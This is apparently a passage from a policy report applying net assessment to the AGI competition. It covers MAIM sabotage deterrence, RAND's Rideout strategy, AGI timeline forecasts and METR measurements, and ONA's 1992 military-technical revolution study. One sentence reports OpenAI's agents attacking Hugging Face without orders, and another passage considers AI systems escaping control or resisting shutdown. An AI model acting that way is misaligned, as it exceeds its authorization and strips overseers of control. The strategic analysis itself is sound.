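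Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project, possibly starting with secretly corrupting a training run and going as far as attacking data centers. Fear of sabotage is supposed to deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have reason to act whether the leading state kept control of a powerful AI or lost it, since either outcome would threaten their survival. MAIM therefore covers both a rival's victory and a shared disaster. The plan also includes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and making more chips at home.

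In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separates two claims in the proposal. The first is that MAIM already exists, because frontier training needs large data centers that rivals can find and attack. The second is that governments should make it more reliable, for example by building data centers far from cities, agreeing on which projects are acceptable, allowing inspections and settling in advance on a series of limited responses.

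Mowshowitz argues that deterrence can work only if every major power takes superintelligence seriously and believes that the others do too. Each must also expect that a rival would intervene and that the intervention would either succeed or lead to total war. He doubts that leaders would be so sure of one another, and points out that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would do enough to stop it from building a bomb. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy Nvidia's chips also suggests that it does not yet see AGI as an emergency worth a war.

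In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is not credible, because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, since superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might start a war over a mistake. He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backward, because it depends on each side's ability to strike first, while peace then depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate.

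In terms of the survival formula, Mazarr's last objection is that MAIM needs p to be high, whereas nuclear deterrence was more stable when p was low, because an attack on the other side's missiles would fail. The 1972 limits on missile defenses are a partial precedent for leaving something exposed on purpose, but they left cities exposed, and neither side agreed to make its retaliatory forces easy to destroy.

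AI models are also harder to destroy than silos in one respect, because developers can copy them. In the earlier example, the attacker destroyed 84 percent of the silos. Suppose a developer keeps ten copies of a model's weights and a saboteur has the same 84 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The saboteur's chance of destroying all ten is 0.84^10, or about 17 percent. A surviving copy still needs computers to run on, so damage to data centers could cause a delay. Mowshowitz reports that Hendrycks and colleagues expect well-funded sabotage to delay a project by months, though he is less confident.

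A delay of months could matter a great deal, which makes MAIM more dangerous. If sabotage delayed American developers by seven months, the average lag of Chinese models, China could catch up even if nobody was close to superintelligence. Beijing would then have a reason to attack for ordinary advantage and call it self-defense, and so would Washington if it ever fell behind.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, defends MAIM against some of these objections. It argues that intelligence agencies and military hackers already prepare to spy on and disrupt rivals, and that Chinese analysts understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. It also argues that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so stopping it is self-defense. The case for preparation is convincing, since planning a cyberattack takes few resources. But it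 does not show that leaders would order an attack in time, or that the other side would treat it as limited.

### Surviving the transition instead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In the language of the time, a force that could "ride out" an attack could absorb it and still retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to discourage attacks and keep the country's options open however AGI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it.

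Rideout, the ability to survive an attack, lowers p, the chance that one warhead destroys a silo. If the Americans had hardened their silos enough to reduce p from 0.6 to 0.3, the two-warhead attack would have left 490 silos instead of 160. An AI developer might get a similar benefit by spreading its computing over more sites, protecting them better and keeping spare equipment. Mazarr recommends much the same measures, plus a mutual pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), another RAND paper, treats resilience as a core element of competing in AI as well as a form of protection.

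Governments would struggle to combine this with MAIM. Every data center the United States protected would be one China could no longer threaten, and vice versa. Governments would have to decide whether a rival's attack on AI is a greater danger than a rival's success with it.

Rideout looks weakest if AI starts improving itself very quickly. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, objects that surviving the transition might then only postpone "strategic irrelevance." The review is a poor source for the strategy's details, but the objection is sound. A missile that survives an attack can still deter, but a surviving data center may be of little use against a rival with far better AI. Mazarr avoids this problem by assuming gradual, uneven progress, though he admits that a single sharp threshold could change his argument.

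The review also warns that Beijing might see hardened American data centers as preparation for a confrontation. During the Cold War, Soviet generals were alarmed because American silos had too little protection. In the 1970s, some American analysts were alarmed by how many shelters and hardened silos the Soviets were building, which they took as evidence that Moscow thought it could survive and win a nuclear war. An American assessor should therefore find out how Chinese planners would interpret hardened data centers before assuming that the protection would reassure them.

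Rideout does less to address loss of control. Stronger power grids and hospital networks would limit the damage from an escaped AI system, whoever had built it. But the strategy does not slow development, so it would not stop developers from building systems they could not control. If a company lost control of a system and could not or would not shut it down, data center defenses built against foreign saboteurs could even make matters worse by obstructing anyone trying to help.

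### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

MAIM and Rideout both assume that AI resembles nuclear weapons closely enough for deterrence to carry over. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments owned their warheads and could count many of each other's launchers. A silo took months to build, and satellites could photograph it. The arms control agreements of the 1970s limited launchers partly because each side could check them by satellite. But companies own frontier AI, and a rival can steal a copy of it. Satellite images can still reveal a large data center, but they cannot show how capable the models inside are. This makes the triggers for MAIM hard to agree on and leaves a state following Rideout unsure what it has to withstand.

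Warheads also did not act on their own. A coded lock had to stop people from using a bomb without authorization, but it did not have to stop the bomb from bypassing the lock itself. Even so, the Soviets considered a system called Dead Hand that would launch missiles automatically if sensors detected a nuclear attack. General Andrian Danilevich told BDM that the Soviets had judged it too dangerous and unreliable and stopped developing it, while other interviewees said that they had deployed it for use in crises. Dead Hand would have followed fixed rules, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders. A hotline would help after such an incident only if the developer had noticed it and told its government.

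Finally, warheads did not improve during a crisis. The United States put its first Minuteman missiles on alert during the Cuban missile crisis, but they were no more accurate at the end than at the beginning. A planner could work out p beforehand and rely on it throughout. At its present pace, AI probably would not change much in two weeks either. But it might change a great deal in a confrontation that lasted months, or if AI systems took over most of the research needed to improve them. If a president then learned that a rival's most important training run would finish in three weeks, he would have only that long to decide whether to attack it.

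## Diagnosing a competition whose timing is unknown

Marshall preferred explaining a competition to predicting how it would end. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a critical essay, notes that he admitted net assessment could not provide clear predictions. During the Cold War it rarely needed to. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, his friend Schlesinger complained in 1960 that American intelligence was "drastically underestimating" the Soviet defense burden, and by 1963 he suspected that the spending was too high to last. His suspicion was sound, but he gave no date, and any date proposed in 1963 would probably have been wrong, because the Soviet Union lasted until 1991. A defense secretary could act on the suspicion without a date, because competing patiently and efficiently made sense whether the Soviet economy had ten years left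 or thirty.

The slow pace of Soviet change also helped. A military budget that grows by 4 percent a year is only about 6 percent larger by the end of an 18-month study. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon*, the White House group that Marshall led was supposed to look about a decade ahead. A new missile could take most of that time to develop.

Marshall did make one judgment about timing in his 1972 paper, where he called the competition "prolonged—indeed, for planning purposes, endless." It ended 19 years later, and the mistake did little harm. But he assumed that nothing would soon end the competition or change its terms, and AGI might do either.

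### Two years or twenty-five

If AGI is two years away, the American government needs access to the best models, protection for their weights and plans for a crisis. A new school curriculum and most new power plants would come too late to matter. If AGI is twenty-five years away, industry, education and the adoption of AI matter most, and a crisis plan written around today's companies will be out of date by then.

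A diagnosis that leaves out timing cannot rank these tasks. The United States leads in chips and China leads in electricity, but the chips matter more if AGI is close, and the electricity matters more if China has twenty years to learn to make good chips of its own.

Participants in RAND's Day After AGI exercises have run into this problem. They face a crisis and recommend a course of action to the president, with someone playing the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

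Participants had to judge whether either claim was true. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead over China to reach an understanding with Beijing. Six runs of a game are weak evidence about what advisers would tell a real president. Still, everyone faced the same scenario, so much of the disagreement must have come from beliefs they already held.

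### What forecasters expect

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when AI would reach the level of an "automated coder," at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, gave a median of mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

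The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, is at the other end. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) gives the panel's definition and survey dates. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, reviews other people's forecasts. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, listed two questions on general AI in July 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports the latest estimate from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

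| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What the AI must do | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Match human intelligence | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | Pass a few set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | Pass harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
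| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | Match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April and May 2026 | Outdo top-tenth professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel's 2050 forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median panelist thought 80 percent likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The RAND Europe report, reposted in May 2026, covers nothing published after November 2025. The Metaculus forecast it cites is from late 2024 and had a median of 2031, so forecasters on that site seem to have moved their estimates slightly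 later between then and July 2026. Hassabis and the AI Futures Project both moved theirs earlier during 2026.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of what METR found during 11 weeks inside Anthropic. On 5 November METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI.

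Different definitions explain only part of the spread. An AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would satisfy most of the panel's definition, yet the panel's median forecast is more than twenty years later. Some forecasts come without a definition. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI.

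Much of the disagreement is about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that requires judgment. METR tested this in November by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites preliminary results that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in choosing promising research, but only on problems with checkable answers. An assessor can't settle this dispute, but he can tell the secretary of defense that the forecast dates depend on it and watch for evidence that bears on it.

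He should also avoid counting the same opinion several times. The people most alarmed by METR's report belong to what Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls a small world, where two of the best-known forecasters are married to each other. Most of them were reacting to one report, from which Anthropic had removed the most important evidence.

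### What can change during an 18-month study

METR's best-known measure is the task time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d).

In 18 months, an AI time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. METR found a seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025, and the AI Futures Project estimated 4 to 4.5 months in April. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, and a horizon of about one working week for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

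| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | What a one-week horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6-fold | 6 working weeks |
| 4 months | 23-fold | 23 working weeks |
| 3.6 months | 32-fold | 32 working weeks |
| 89 days | 71-fold | 71 working weeks |

Marshall's panel allowed at most 18 months for its follow-up study in 1970. If an assessor spent that long on AI, starting when models could do a week's work, they would be able to do six weeks' work or more than a year's by the time he delivered his findings, depending on how fast they improved. Cutting the study to six months would help only partly, since a quantity that doubles every four months still nearly triples in six.

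However, the recent horizons are unreliable. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is less than half a working week. In March it had already corrected recent values downward by up to 20 percent. The November update added much longer tasks, but the times humans need for these are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure."

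Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data OpenAI released on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If Naam is right, the table exaggerates how quickly an assessment of AI's practical uses would go out of date.

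Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would not give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what length of task AGI corresponds to. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubt that any finite horizon corresponds even to an automated coder. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

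### Assessing without a single date

Assessors have always described several futures, so they could compare a short timeline with a long one. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sorts the possibilities by how far AI will advance and how easily a rival can catch up. If AI leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive and justify enormous spending at the frontier. If progress is limited and uneven, the money would be better spent on adopting AI. If a rival can catch up quickly by stealing weights or training on a model's answers, frontier spending buys less in both cases unless the developer can keep its secrets.

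Such scenarios need to be specific enough that officials can compare them with events and see where the scenarios went wrong. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working out a detailed story is valuable even if that story is unlikely.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, urges governments to prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI within five years. This is sensible if a government can afford it, but one that cannot has to decide how much weight to give each scenario. If the assessor does not decide, a budget official will, perhaps without realizing it.

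The weights need not be precise. Suppose, with invented values, that crisis preparations are worth 10 if AGI arrives within three years and 2 if it comes later, while a training program for industry is worth 1 and 6. If p is the chance of early arrival, the preparations are the better purchase when

10p + 2(1 − p) > p + 6(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 31 percent. The secretary then has to decide only whether early arrival is more or less likely than that. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues falls above the line, and an expert whose median is 2050 would presumably fall well below it. This does not settle who is right, but it reduces an argument about dates to one about a single probability.

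#### CNAS's four phases

CNAS avoids the question of dates by assuming that AGI is imminent or already exists. It divides the competition into four phases:

- both countries are pursuing AGI
- one is on the verge of it
- one has it and the other does not
- both have it.

An assessor could work out priorities for each phase in advance. For example, CNAS wants the United States to be ready to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. That is a task for the third phase, but the spies would have to be in place during the first.

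CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight. The order of the phases also doesn't show how long each will last. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that much of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when rivals are likely to misjudge each other. If so, how long the second phase lasts matters as much as when it begins. The scheme also treats a country as having AGI when one of its companies builds it, even though the company might refuse to share it or lose control of it.

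#### Indicators that trigger a review

An assessor who cannot say when AGI will come can still say what evidence should make officials revisit their assessment. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of frontier models. Inputs are often easier to see. Negele and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and that one leading projection names electricity as the greatest potential bottleneck. Indicators should be able to lengthen the expected timeline as well as shorten it. Long delays in powering new data centers, for example, would be a reason to expect AGI later.

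The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for a response. If officials want to be ready when an indicator reaches level L, and they need T months to prepare, they should act when it reaches

L / 2^(T/d).

Suppose planners want to be ready for models that can do tasks that take a person a 50-week working year, and they need 12 months to prepare. If the models' time horizon doubles every four months, planners should start when it reaches about six weeks. If it doubles every seven months, they could wait until it reaches about 15 weeks. Starting from a one-week horizon in November 2026, a four-month doubling time would bring the horizon to six weeks in less than 11 months.

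Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer another indicator, coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. But he regards 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, and starting from there would take 44 months, moving the date almost two years later, to the spring of 2030.

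METR's November report shows how such a trigger might work and how it might fail. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts within five days, whereas an office halfway through an 18-month study might have carried on as planned. But officials could not have checked the evidence, because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most useful. According to Infobae, the measure of acceleration relied on tasks that are easy to verify, and METR acknowledged that the earlier comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A government that wants to act on this kind of indicator needs someone who can see the unredacted data. Mother Jones reports that even METR's access currently depends on company policy.

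#### Choices that hold up on any timeline

The remaining option is to favor measures worth having whenever AGI arrives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below half. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes this will happen later, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, draw a similar conclusion from foreign policy. Leaders foresaw many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks and the Arab revolutions, but had not planned for the worst forms those trends could take. Chorev and Predd think nobody can know AI's path, and want leaders to be ready to adapt to events that could force decisions this decade.

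Protecting model weights passes this test, because theft would hurt the United States in two years or in twenty-five. So does a government laboratory that can test models for itself, which would have helped with both claims in RAND's exercise. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend also passes, since an AI industry that can withstand an attack is useful on any timeline. Faster adoption partly passes. Vandenbroeck recommends it over "dashing for something that might not exist," but companies that already use AI well would also be quicker to use AGI.

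The boldest measures are usually not useful on every timeline. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause if AI is about to take over AI research. If AGI is decades away, a pause now would have large drawbacks and prevent little harm. A crash program to build AGI first has the same weakness. An official who chooses only measures that are useful on every timeline therefore rules out both, even though one of them might be the most important decision available if AGI is two years away.

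### Whether refusing to forecast is a bet on slow change

Critics of a purely diagnostic approach can argue that it still contains a forecast. An office that spends 18 months on a study assumes that its subject will still be recognizable at the end. Governments also keep funding what they funded last year unless someone gives them a reason to stop, so leaving out timing favors the priorities that suit a distant AGI. Bracken's warning about governments that have no estimate also applies here.

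Recent experience supports this reply. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has a position to defend, but he says his own numbers were also too low. Eighteen months is a short record, and progress over the next 18 could be slower than forecast.

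Those who distrust forecasts reply that a date invites more confidence than it deserves. The AI Futures Project is the best example. In August its forecasters felt somewhat more confident than before, and Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of estimating when an automated coder would arrive had given nearly the same answer, though he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. Less than three months later, METR reported an acceleration that even the project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance. The August model was badly off unless METR is wrong, in which case the November forecast rests on a mistake.

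Forecasts can also be meant to influence their audience. Hassabis acknowledged that he had used some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. The Dispatch (2025) published an argument for humility on the ground that nobody knows whether AGI is possible. If an assessment named 2027 as the date and nothing happened that year, officials might ignore the same office's next warning.

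The reply is the stronger of the two arguments. Overconfidence, unlike silence, can be partly cured if a forecaster states a probability, defines the event and lets others check the result. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one would have been better. It gives the prediction about a 6 percent chance of coming true. That estimate predates METR's November report, but anyone will be able to score it by the middle of 2027.

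An assessor can use this work without becoming a forecaster. He can quote several outside forecasts with their dates and definitions, show which decisions depend on which forecast is right, and revise the assessment every few months instead of every few years. No rule of net assessment forbids this, because the method is not a single well-defined procedure, as *Surviving and shaping long term competitions* observes. ONA itself took a position on timing in 1992, when it judged that a revolution in warfare was only beginning.

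## The 1992 assessment of a military-technical revolution

Marshall wanted the 1992 assessment to determine whether improvements in precision weapons, sensors and computers would together change war as much as tanks and aircraft carriers had between the world wars. Andrew Krepinevich, an Army lieutenant colonel on his staff, wrote it, and ONA circulated it in July 1992. Ten years later the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank that Krepinevich then directed, published it with new prefaces by both men as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002). It is the closest precedent in ONA's public work for assessing AGI, because nobody knew how far the technology would advance or how soon.

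### A Soviet theory about American weapons

In the 1970s NATO expected Soviet tank armies to attack Central Europe in successive waves. The Pentagon responded with projects such as Assault Breaker, in which airborne radar would find the later waves far behind the front and missiles would release guided munitions over them. The US Army at first planned to use more precision weapons within a fairly conventional defense. Soviet theorists thought the same weapons would transform war. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in a May 1984 article that they could make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive, close to weapons of mass destruction in effect. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (Watts 2011) quotes the article and explains the Soviet term "reconnaissance-strike complex," a network of sensors, automated command and guided missiles.

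Oddly, the theory came from the side without the weapons. Adamsky (2010), in *The Culture of Military Innovation*, compares three countries and attributes their differences to culture. The Americans built the technology for about a decade before rethinking war, the Soviets had the theory first, and the Israelis were the first to use the weapons in battle and the last to theorize about them. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Soviet theorists tended to see the history of war as a series of revolutions, so they were looking for the next one. Krepinevich adds that they were anxious about a more advanced rival. Ogarkov also wanted more money for advanced conventional weapons, and he lost his post four months after the article appeared. Adamsky judges that the Soviet state could not put the theory into practice.

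ONA noticed the Soviet writings in the mid-to-late 1970s, but the Pentagon took almost a decade to accept their main idea, according to Adamsky's chapter *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*. Marshall was persuaded by 1987. On 24 January 1991, a week into the air campaign against Iraq, he asked Krepinevich how they would recognize a new blitzkrieg. Krepinevich had joined the office to work on the military balance in Europe, which was becoming less relevant as the Warsaw Pact fell apart.

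The formal work began that August. It drew on many panels of experts and used hardly any secret information, because the subject was the future. Marshall hoped the panels would at least produce a common vocabulary.

### Why new weapons were not enough

Krepinevich defined a military-technical revolution as a fundamental change in how wars are fought. He argued that such a revolution requires new technology, military systems that use it, new operational concepts (ideas about how to fight with those systems) and organizations able to carry out those concepts.

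The German victory over France in 1940 shows why all four matter. Both armies had tanks, aircraft and radios, but the French planned to use theirs to fight more effectively in the same way they had fought the First World War. The British also had the concept, since their strategists were the first to describe something like blitzkrieg, but they never reorganized their army around it. Only Germany had all four, and the Treaty of Versailles had helped. It took away Germany's tanks and planes, so German officers could plan a new kind of army without old equipment to protect.

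Aircraft carriers followed a similar pattern. British naval aircraft belonged for years to the Royal Air Force, which had other priorities. The US Navy owned its aircraft and judged a carrier by how many flights it could launch. Its carriers became far more important than Britain's in the Second World War.

In 1992 the United States had the technology and many of the systems for a military-technical revolution. The emerging concept was to blind an enemy and strike his most important targets all at once, without first defeating his army. Krepinevich warned that, under this concept, two equal powers that depended on fragile information networks would each want to strike first, and their forces might end up on hair-trigger alert with much of the firing automated.

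Organization was furthest behind. During the Gulf War the military shipped tons of maps, but most did not reach the units that needed them, and some commanders worked from grids sketched on paper. Headquarters had added staff to handle the flood of information, but this had not worked. Krepinevich thought that commands needed fewer layers and that junior officers needed direct access to information their superiors had been rationing. Senior officers would have to give up some power and protect the careers of younger ones who took up the new ideas. Early trials would often go badly, which would give opponents a reason to end the effort.

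Marshall thought technology would be the least important element of the mature revolution. In 1993 ONA began calling it a "revolution in military affairs" because too many readers had taken "military-technical" to mean new equipment.

### Timing, rivals and complacency

Krepinevich compared 1992 to the early 1920s, and the Gulf War to the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, where British tanks broke through the German lines but could not hold the ground. He expected the change to take another 10 to 20 years, or longer. Earlier changes had also been slow. In his 1994 *National Interest* article, "Cavalry to Computer", he noted that cannon reached European battlefields in numbers about sixty years after Roger Bacon's gunpowder recipe of 1267, and took almost another century to change war. But he also saw the intervals shrinking, and thought robotics or biotechnology might overtake the current revolution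 before it was complete.

He thought Germany and Japan, and perhaps France and Russia, could compete at once if they chose. China, India and others might begin to compete seriously in about ten years. But he thought the most formidable threat of the next 10 to 20 years would probably be a poorer "streetfighter state" with missiles and perhaps nuclear weapons. It would avoid open battle, hide its forces among civilians and try to make any war long and bloody.

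In *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), Krepinevich warned that victory in the Gulf War could make the United States complacent, as victory in 1918 had made the French and British armies. He noted that the United States had needed nearly six months to prepare, had used only a fraction of its weapons' potential and had faced an enemy who missed many simple countermeasures. He found little sign that the Pentagon was preparing for large changes. He listed "sunset systems" that would matter less in future, including tanks, manned aircraft, large warships and large satellites. Yet he did not want to scrap them, since no equal rival existed and their replacements might soon be obsolete too. He recommended no major near-term change in defense policy. He ended with four questions for senior officials about how to find innovations, encourage them, buy weapons for experiments and work with allies.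 The original had a covering memo urging its recipient to read the four pages on these questions.

Defense leaders soon accepted that a revolution was under way (*The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, Issues in Science and Technology), but reorganizing the armed forces was much harder. A skeptical 2016 Brookings chapter calls the Pentagon an "official convert" and notes that its late-1990s plans promised "dominant battlefield knowledge."

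### How the claims held up

Krepinevich hedged most of his claims with "likely" or "may," so the verdicts below are judgments about emphasis as much as accuracy.

| Claim in 1992 | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Precision weapons will become central | 8 percent of American air munitions in the 1991 war, about 65 percent in 2003 | Right |
| The change will take 10 to 20 years or longer | Armed forces adapted slowly | Right, but hard to disprove |
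| Germany and Japan are among the most capable potential rivals, with China behind | China became the main rival | Poor guide to who would compete |
| Rivals will try to keep American forces out instead of matching them | China built missiles to threaten carriers and bases | Right |
| Weaker enemies will use insurgency and foreign sanctuaries | Iraq and Afghanistan | Right, but little studied |
| Strikes on key targets may decide a war quickly | Ukraine survived Russia's opening strikes | Wrong in Ukraine |
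| High costs will keep most states out | Both sides in Ukraine used cheap drones | Wrong at short range |
| Tanks, manned aircraft and large ships will matter less | More vulnerable, but still in wide use | Partly right |

#### Precision weapons and slow armed forces

American forces used more than 230,000 munitions in the 1991 air campaign and fewer than 28,000 in the 2003 campaign against Iraq. By the percentages in the table, roughly 18,000 were guided in each campaign. The main difference was that the Americans dropped about 200,000 fewer unguided weapons in 2003. The Defense Science Board estimated after the 1991 war that a guided weapon was 12 to 20 times as effective as an unguided one per target destroyed. If that ratio held across the whole campaign, guided weapons made up 8 percent of the munitions used in 1991 but accounted for between half and two-thirds of the targets destroyed.

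In 1993 Marshall compared the American military's progress to that of militaries in "perhaps" 1922, early in the interwar period, and in 2008 he said it was still "not at 1930." At an ONA workshop the next year, one participant argued that it had already reached the equivalent of the early 1960s. Watts explains that Marshall's opponents were counting guided weapons, while Marshall wanted to see forces that could fight an enemy who also had them. Iraq and the Taliban had not tested American forces in this way, just as Poland had not tested Germany's in 1939.

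His measure was better, but it made the timing claim nearly impossible to disprove, because he could say that the revolution had not matured as long as no two equal powers fought. By his own dates, the military had taken 15 years to advance as far as interwar militaries had in seven or eight years at most. CSBA (2011) quotes Watts as saying that the contest people had imagined in the 1990s, with precision weapons on both sides, had not developed as most observers expected.

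The prediction about organizations has stronger support. By 2005 an Air Force and Pentagon research program had apparently produced a small flying weapon that could circle over an area, recognize a target such as a mobile missile launcher and attack it without further instructions. The Air Force dropped it because senior airmen were uneasy about autonomous weapons. The Army kept a version going until 2010, then cancelled it too. Watts blames a habit of tight control over attacks and a failure to see why such a weapon was needed. The airmen's caution about machines choosing targets was reasonable, but their decision also fits Krepinevich's warning that a working technology can fail to change an armed force.

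#### China's missiles

China is the best evidence for the claim about keeping American forces out. After the United States sent two carrier groups toward Taiwan in 1996, China began building missiles and sensors that could threaten such groups, including a version of the DF-21 ballistic missile meant to hit ships up to 1,500 kilometers away. An American F/A-18E fighter can fly about 720 to 830 kilometers to a target and return without refueling, so a carrier outside the missile's range would be roughly twice as far away as its fighters could reach. In 2009 the Pentagon estimated that China had 80 to 90 DF-21s of all kinds. By 2023 it estimated that China had about 1,000 medium-range ballistic missiles, the class that includes the DF-21.

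Hitting a carrier is still hard. Half an hour after a satellite spots one, it could be anywhere in an area of 700 square nautical miles, so the sensors have to keep tracking it. Nobody has fired such a missile at a carrier in battle, and the Americans would try to blind the satellites and radars first. Krepinevich was right about the direction of the threat, but he ranked China below Germany and Japan because he judged countries mainly by technology and money, although he himself noted that America's advanced allies had little incentive to compete. China did have an incentive, and his estimate that it might compete fully within twenty years was about right.

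#### Iraq and Afghanistan

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan supported the assessment's warning that if American troops had to occupy a country, the enemy might turn to insurgency and terrorism and shelter in a neighboring state, as the Taliban later did in Pakistan. But Krepinevich had imagined a well-armed government with missiles, and the insurgents were much weaker groups. He left a closer study of countermeasures to unconventional war out of this first effort, and the Pentagon was more interested in what he wrote about sensors and strikes. Watts concludes from these wars that better sensors will not remove confusion and chance from fighting, especially in cities and mountains.

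#### Drones in Ukraine and Biddle's criticism

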